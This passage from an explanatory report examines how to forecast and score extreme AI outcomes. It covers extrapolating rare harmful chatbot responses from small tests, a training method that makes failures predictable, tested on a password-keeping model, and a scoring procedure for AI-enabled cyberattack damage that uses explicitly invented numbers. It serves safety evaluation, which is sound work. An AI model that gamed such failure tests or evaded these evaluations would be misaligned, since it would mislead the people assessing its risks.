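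Replays can't show whether skill in the simulation carries over to the real world. A game's rules determine which disasters can happen and how often, and forecasters can learn this by watching enough games. The dispute about AI catastrophe is largely about what the real world's rules are. Alexander makes a more modest case for Freeciv. He accepts that the real world is harder to forecast, but sees no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary forecasts and forecasts of cause and effect should be different in the game. That is plausible, but no one has shown it yet.

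### Rare failures of AI systems

People use AI systems so much that real extreme outcomes also occur, and forecasts of them resolve quickly. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a chat model likely to do something it should refuse, a test with a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but a deployment with ten billion prompts will contain about a hundred. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains and extends a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025 for forecasting these failures from a small test.

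The method needs a risk score that shows how close the model came to failing on each prompt, such as a transformed probability of a harmful response. The evaluator scores M prompts and keeps the k highest scores (Schwarzer and Niekum mostly use ten). The i-th highest score gets an estimated frequency of i/(M + 1), so with 999 prompts, the highest counts as a one-in-1,000 score. Let S(t) be the fraction of all prompts that score above t. The method assumes that, far enough into the tail,

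log S(t) ≈ at + b,

which is a straight line. The evaluator fits a and b to the k highest scores and extends the line. The forecast of the score that only one prompt in n exceeds is −(log n + b)/a. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

For example, let p be the probability of a harmful response, and let the score be −log(−log p), which Schwarzer and Niekum use in one experiment. Suppose the fitted line gives p = 10⁻⁶ for the one-in-100 prompt and 10⁻⁴ for the one-in-1,000 prompt. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and a straight line on this scale means it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in rarity. Without having seen a harmful response, the evaluator then forecasts that p is 0.2% for the one-in-10,000 prompt, 1.7% for the one-in-100,000 prompt and 6.5% for the one-in-a-million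 prompt.

The forecast can be wrong even if the tail is a straight line, because the few highest scores depend partly on luck. With the usual frequency estimates, this tends to make the forecast too high. If the tail is heavier than the line implies, the forecast is too low. The worst errors occur when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test, because the line then describes only the prompts that were tested.

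Schwarzer and Niekum took real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. That forecast extrapolated to only about eight times as many prompts, and a forecast for a billion prompts would have to extrapolate much further.

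Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. If common prompts carry little information about rare ones, no method that uses only common prompts can succeed, but training can change how the model behaves on both. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They then measure how far a forecast based on the test set is from the highest scores in the simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce that error. To keep the model from becoming more predictable by behaving worse, they let each prompt influence training only in the direction that lowers its own risk score.

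The researchers tested this on a language model that had to keep a password secret and on a software agent that had to cross a grid with rare traps. In the password game, the training cut the squared forecast error on new tasks by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only minimized risk. It also reduced worst-case risk in that game about as much as minimizing risk directly did. In the grid, it cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance. A gentler version of the training also improved forecasts for the toxic prompts, typically cutting squared error by a factor of about three.

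These results are much better than any for catastrophe forecasts, because the researchers could check them against thousands of outcomes. Evaluators could use the same kind of data to test forecasters, by showing them the scores from 1,000 prompts and asking them to predict the worst score in the next ten million. Large errors on this test would be a good reason to doubt a forecaster's other tail forecasts.

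However, the method predicts how badly one model will respond to one prompt. Whether a bad response leads to mass deaths also depends on who acts on it, how many systems fail in the same way at once, and how quickly people notice. Nobody has a risk score for those factors. If a catastrophe would start with a kind of situation that no test includes, extrapolating from the tests would probably underestimate its probability.

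## A procedure for evaluating forecasts of extreme AI outcomes

Damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks is much easier to score than extinction. It recurs, it has a size in dollars, and after all but the very worst years people would still be around to add it up. An evaluator could collect forecasts of it every year. A workable procedure has seven steps, some of which researchers recommend and some of which are inferences from their results:

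| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose one measurable harm and set a ladder of severity thresholds | Inference, though several surveys and dashboards already use ladders |
| 2. Collect a probability for every rung | Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring several thresholds in the upper tail |
| 3. Fix the weights in advance | Inference from the theory of weighted scores; Lerch and colleagues give similar advice for single-number forecasts |
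| 4. Score every period, including uneventful ones | Lerch and colleagues call using all cases "arguably the only remedy" for the forecaster's dilemma |
| 5. Report weighted and unweighted scores together | Inference; Lerch and colleagues publish both but don't make it a rule |
| 6. Compare with no-change and base-rate forecasts | Inference from the XPT, where simple rules did very well |
| 7. State the uncertainty | Lerch and colleagues test score differences; Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods |

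### Choosing the harm and the rungs

Suppose the thresholds are yearly worldwide damage above $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Before anyone makes a forecast, the evaluator has to decide which costs count, which year an attack belongs to, whose damage estimates to use, and which revision of them, since estimates change for years after a large attack. Any rule for choosing the revision will do if it is set by then. Lerch and colleagues had the same problem with economic growth figures, which statistical agencies keep revising, and used the second published estimate throughout.

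The hardest term to define is "AI-enabled". A broad definition would count every attack in which the attackers used AI at some stage. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so if criminals used AI in crimes that caused just 5% of those losses, damage under the broad definition would already exceed $1 billion. A narrow definition would count only damage that would not have happened without AI. That is closer to what people want to know, but no one can observe it directly. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine cyber risk models to analyze how this "uplift" varies with AI systems' benchmark scores. An evaluator could use a model like theirs to settle the question, but would then score forecasters partly on how well they predict the model's output.

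The answer format also matters. MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm for each AI risk. This ensures that the chance of passing a higher level never exceeds the chance of passing a lower one. But people who answer in whole points can't express a chance between zero and 1%, where most of the disagreement about the highest levels lies. To avoid this, a survey can ask for the chance of passing each level in odds or decimals, then check that the answers never rise with severity.

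### A worked example with invented numbers

All the forecasts, weights and damage figures in this example are invented. Two forecasters agree about the lowest rung and disagree more and more above it:

| Damage in the year (invented) | Weight | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $1 billion | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Above $10 billion | 10 | 5% | 1% |
| Above $100 billion | 100 | 1% | 0.05% |
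| Above $1 trillion | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The score is the weighted sum of the Brier scores on the four rungs, and lower is better. It is a threshold-weighted CRPS with a sum in place of the integral, a substitution that Lerch and colleagues say may be needed in practice. Weights that grow tenfold per rung make each dollar of damage count about equally, while equal weights make each tenfold increase in damage count equally.

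If damage is $3 billion, only the first rung is passed, and A's score is

1 × 0.8² + 10 × 0.05² + 100 × 0.01² + 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.676.

B's score is 0.641, so B leads narrowly. If damage is $30 billion, it also passes the second rung, and A scores 9.68 and B 10.44. A then leads by a much larger margin.

B gains 0.035 on A in every year that stays below $10 billion, and A gains 0.765 in every year between $10 billion and $100 billion. If a fraction f of years are of the second kind and none are worse, A has the better average when

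0.765f > 0.035(1 − f),

which means f must be above 4.4%, or about one year in 23. On the $10 billion rung alone, A would need only 3%, halfway between the two forecasts. The hurdle is higher because A also pays a small penalty each year on the top two rungs, which in this case are never passed. If they are sometimes passed, and each tenfold increase in damage is ten times rarer, A needs a $10 billion year only about once in 29 years.

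With equal weights, the scores are 0.643 for A and 0.640 for B after a $3 billion year, and 1.54 for A and 1.62 for B after a $30 billion year. A then has the better average if more than 3.1% of years fall between $10 billion and $100 billion, again assuming none are worse. If the true rate were 4%, A would have the better unweighted average and B the better weighted one, so an evaluator should publish both.

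### Simple rules as competitors

A forecaster who can't beat a simple rule has not shown any skill. Suppose that last year's damage was $3 billion and that four of the past 20 years were above $1 billion (also invented). A no-change rule gives the first rung 100% and the others zero. A base-rate rule gives the first rung 20% and, because nothing larger has happened yet, assumes that each higher rung is ten times less likely. The weighted scores are:

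| Forecast (invented) | $0.5 billion year | $3 billion year | $30 billion year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.076 | 0.676 | 9.68 |
| B | 0.041 | 0.641 | 10.44 |
| No change | 1.000 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Base rate | 0.044 | 0.644 | 10.24 |

The no-change rule scores perfectly when damage is the same as the year before and very badly when damage falls. The base-rate rule is never the best or the worst of the four, so it is a useful standard. However, its score depends on the assumption about the higher rungs. If it gave zero probability to everything that had never happened, it would beat B in every year with damage below $10 billion.

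The base rate also depends on the historical period chosen. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, studies malicious programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. It reports that from 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the recent major attacks. A base rate from the last 15 years would therefore leave out individual hackers, whom AI might bring back as a threat.

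For cybercrime in general, real data are available. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The expert panel's median forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected in May and June 2026, compare with two simple rules as follows:

| Year | No change | Same growth rate as 2022–2025 | Experts, slow AI progress | Experts, rapid AI progress |
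|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $21 billion | $27 billion | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $21 billion | $43 billion | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $21 billion | $87 billion | $46 billion | $70 billion |

By 2031 the growth rule's projection is above the experts' median forecast, even for rapid progress, so the experts expect growth to slow down. The yearly FBI figures will show whether they were right. A ladder on total cybercrime would also avoid arguments about which attacks involved AI, but it would be less informative about AI because it would count attacks of every kind.

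### How much a record proves

If none of the first ten years in the invented example exceeds $10 billion, B leads by exactly 0.035 each year. The Diebold-Mariano test statistic is then undefined because the lead never varies. If the forecasts changed slightly from year to year, the test could show overwhelming evidence for B.

The evidence for B is weak. If eight of those years were below $1 billion and two were between $1 billion and $10 billion, that record would be only 1.6 times as probable under B's forecasts as under A's. Even if A's forecasts were exactly right, there would be a 60% chance of a decade with no year above $10 billion, which would put B ahead. If one of the eight years below $1 billion were instead a $30 billion year, the record would be 2.6 times as probable under A's forecasts as under B's.

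The expected evidence reaches 20 to 1 after about 57 years if A is right and after about 101 years if B is right. An evaluator should therefore publish the likelihood ratio and the number of times each rung was passed, along with any significance test. Average scores alone would make ten uneventful years look far more conclusive than they are.

Forecasts made several years ahead need another correction. If forecasters predict three years ahead every year, one surprise can cause errors in several overlapping forecasts. Lerch and colleagues note that even ideal forecasts made k periods ahead can have errors correlated up to k − 1 periods apart, and they include those correlations when estimating the variability.

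### Events with a shared cause

Separate ladders for many countries or industries would provide more data, but not much more evidence if a single computer worm caused all of them to rise in the same week.

When outcomes share a cause, scoring also rewards gambling. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether later tosses each have a two-thirds or one-third chance of heads. An honest forecaster says 50% for every toss and gets an average logarithmic score of 0.69 (lower is better). One gambler always says two thirds and another always says one third. In a long enough series, the gambler who is right about the hidden coin averages about 0.64 and the other about 0.87, so the honest forecaster almost always comes second.

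Similarly, a forecaster who wants to top a one-year ranking might bet that a huge attack will hit every country, or that none will. Prizes for the best forecaster of a single year would encourage this kind of gambling. Over many series with new hidden coins, each gambler would average about 0.75 and the honest forecaster would win. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts for each.

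### Disputes over what AI caused

On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country would be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community gave this a 1% chance, and the question resolved as no. That resolution was probably easy, but if a large attack had happened, the answer would have depended on what journalists and officials said about it, and an attacker's use of AI may leave no trace.

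Another problem is that a question can leave unclear which losses count as caused by AI. Technology stocks lost about $1 trillion when the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI model became famous. A commenter on *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a comparison of questions on the platforms Manifold and Metaculus, asked whether that counted. The reply was that two of the questions did not explicitly rule it out, though their creators probably meant something that AI caused more directly.

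Mistakes like this could ruin a ladder's scores. If an evaluator in the invented example wrongly recorded a $3 billion year as a $1 trillion year, A would gain a lead of 4.6 over B, and B would need about 133 ordinary years to catch up. The rules should therefore exclude falls in share prices and name a panel that decides disputed cases without seeing the forecasts. If the panel is split, the evaluator can publish the scores under both answers, and the dispute doesn't matter much if the same forecaster wins under both.

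### Forecasts that change what happens

Scoring rules assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Lerch and colleagues mention in a footnote that marketing researchers had earlier used the name "forecaster's dilemma" for cases where it does, such as when a sales forecast influences which products a company develops. Forecasts of AI disasters are meant to affect the outcome, since there is little point in publishing them if no one acts.

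Suppose a government pays for extra cyber defenses whenever the published chance of a $10 billion year is at least 3%, and the defenses reduce that chance from 5% to 1% (invented numbers again). No published forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast of 3% or more triggers the defenses and lowers the chance to 1%, while any lower forecast leaves the chance at 5%.

Publishing exactly 3% gives the best expected Brier score on that rung, 0.0103, even though 3% is not the true chance with or without the defenses. Publishing 5% gives 0.0115, and publishing 1% gives 0.0491. The score is no longer proper, because the forecaster is choosing the outcome's probability as well as predicting it. The incentive favors safety here only because rarer events are easier to predict. A forecast that made an attack almost certain would also score well.

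Asking for two forecasts, one with the defenses and one without, would give the government more useful information. AIRO's launch paper includes preliminary forecasts under different policies, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But only the forecast for the policy that the government chooses can be scored. A forecaster who gave a 50% chance of a $10 billion year without defenses would ensure that the government bought them, so that forecast could never be scored.

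A partial solution is to recruit a second, similar group and keep its forecasts sealed until the year is over. These forecasters would have to predict how the government responds to the published forecasts, but could not influence it with their own. Their scores would give a fairer idea of how good such forecasters are. If the published group's warning prevented a disaster, that group would still deserve some credit that no score based on outcomes can give.

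Disasters can also change policy. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some members of the expert panel expected smaller "warning events" to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a $30 billion year could make a $1 trillion year less likely, and forecasters should be free to revise the whole ladder afterwards.

### When the lower rungs say little about the top

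People care most about the top rung, but they will hardly ever be able to test forecasts for it against the record. A century without a $1 trillion year would be only 10% more probable under B's forecast for that rung than under A's. In practice, people will assume that whoever did better on the lower rungs is also right about the top one.

Skill at forecasting smaller disasters may not carry over to larger ones, even when both come from the same kind of attack. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* concludes that attacks causing $10 billion in damage appear "qualitatively easier" than attacks causing $100 billion. The most capable states may already be able to carry out $100 billion attacks, but the prospect of retaliation seems to deter them outside of war. The frequency of $10 billion attacks might therefore depend mostly on what AI allows less capable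 attackers to do, and the frequency of $100 billion attacks on whether powerful states go to war. A forecaster could be excellent at predicting what less capable attackers will do without having any special insight into whether states will go to war.

Publishing the score for each rung separately helps with this problem, which different weights can't fix. It also helps to ask forecasters in advance what would have to happen for damage to reach the next rung. If their answer involves different attackers or a different kind of failure, a good record on the lower rungs should count for much less, and the kind of earlier events that conditional trees identify may be more informative.

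### What current projects already do

AIRO includes the first two steps, and because it runs weekly, it could easily collect a full ladder for cyber damage at the start of each year. But its thresholds combine deaths, illness and economic damage, so an evaluator would have to convert all three into one unit before scoring any forecasts.

Most benchmarks with a scoring record lack the ladder of thresholds. Merrill and colleagues say that existing benchmarks for language models, including ForecastBench, report only yes-or-no or single-threshold scores. But ForecastBench contains something close to a two-rung ladder. Paleka and colleagues list its question templates, two of which use a database of armed conflict and unrest. One is whether a country will have more events of some type in a 30-day period than its recent average. The other is whether it will have more than ten times as many, after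 adding one to the average so that a quiet country doesn't pass the threshold with a single event.

About half of the 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulate came from that database. Where forecasters answered both versions for the same country and date, an evaluator could already score the two as a ladder and check whether skill on the lower rung predicts skill on the upper one. This would take little effort and would test the assumption that matters most for forecasts of AI catastrophe, although on a very different subject.

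The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in fall 2026, but it is unclear whether it has done so. If the questions stop at the 90th percentile, the answers will provide little information about extreme outcomes. Both invented forecasters put that percentile between $1 billion and $10 billion, so they could give identical answers up to it and still differ twentyfold in the probability they assign to a $100 billion year. Asking for the 99th percentile would distinguish them, since A's is $100 billion and B's is $10 billion.
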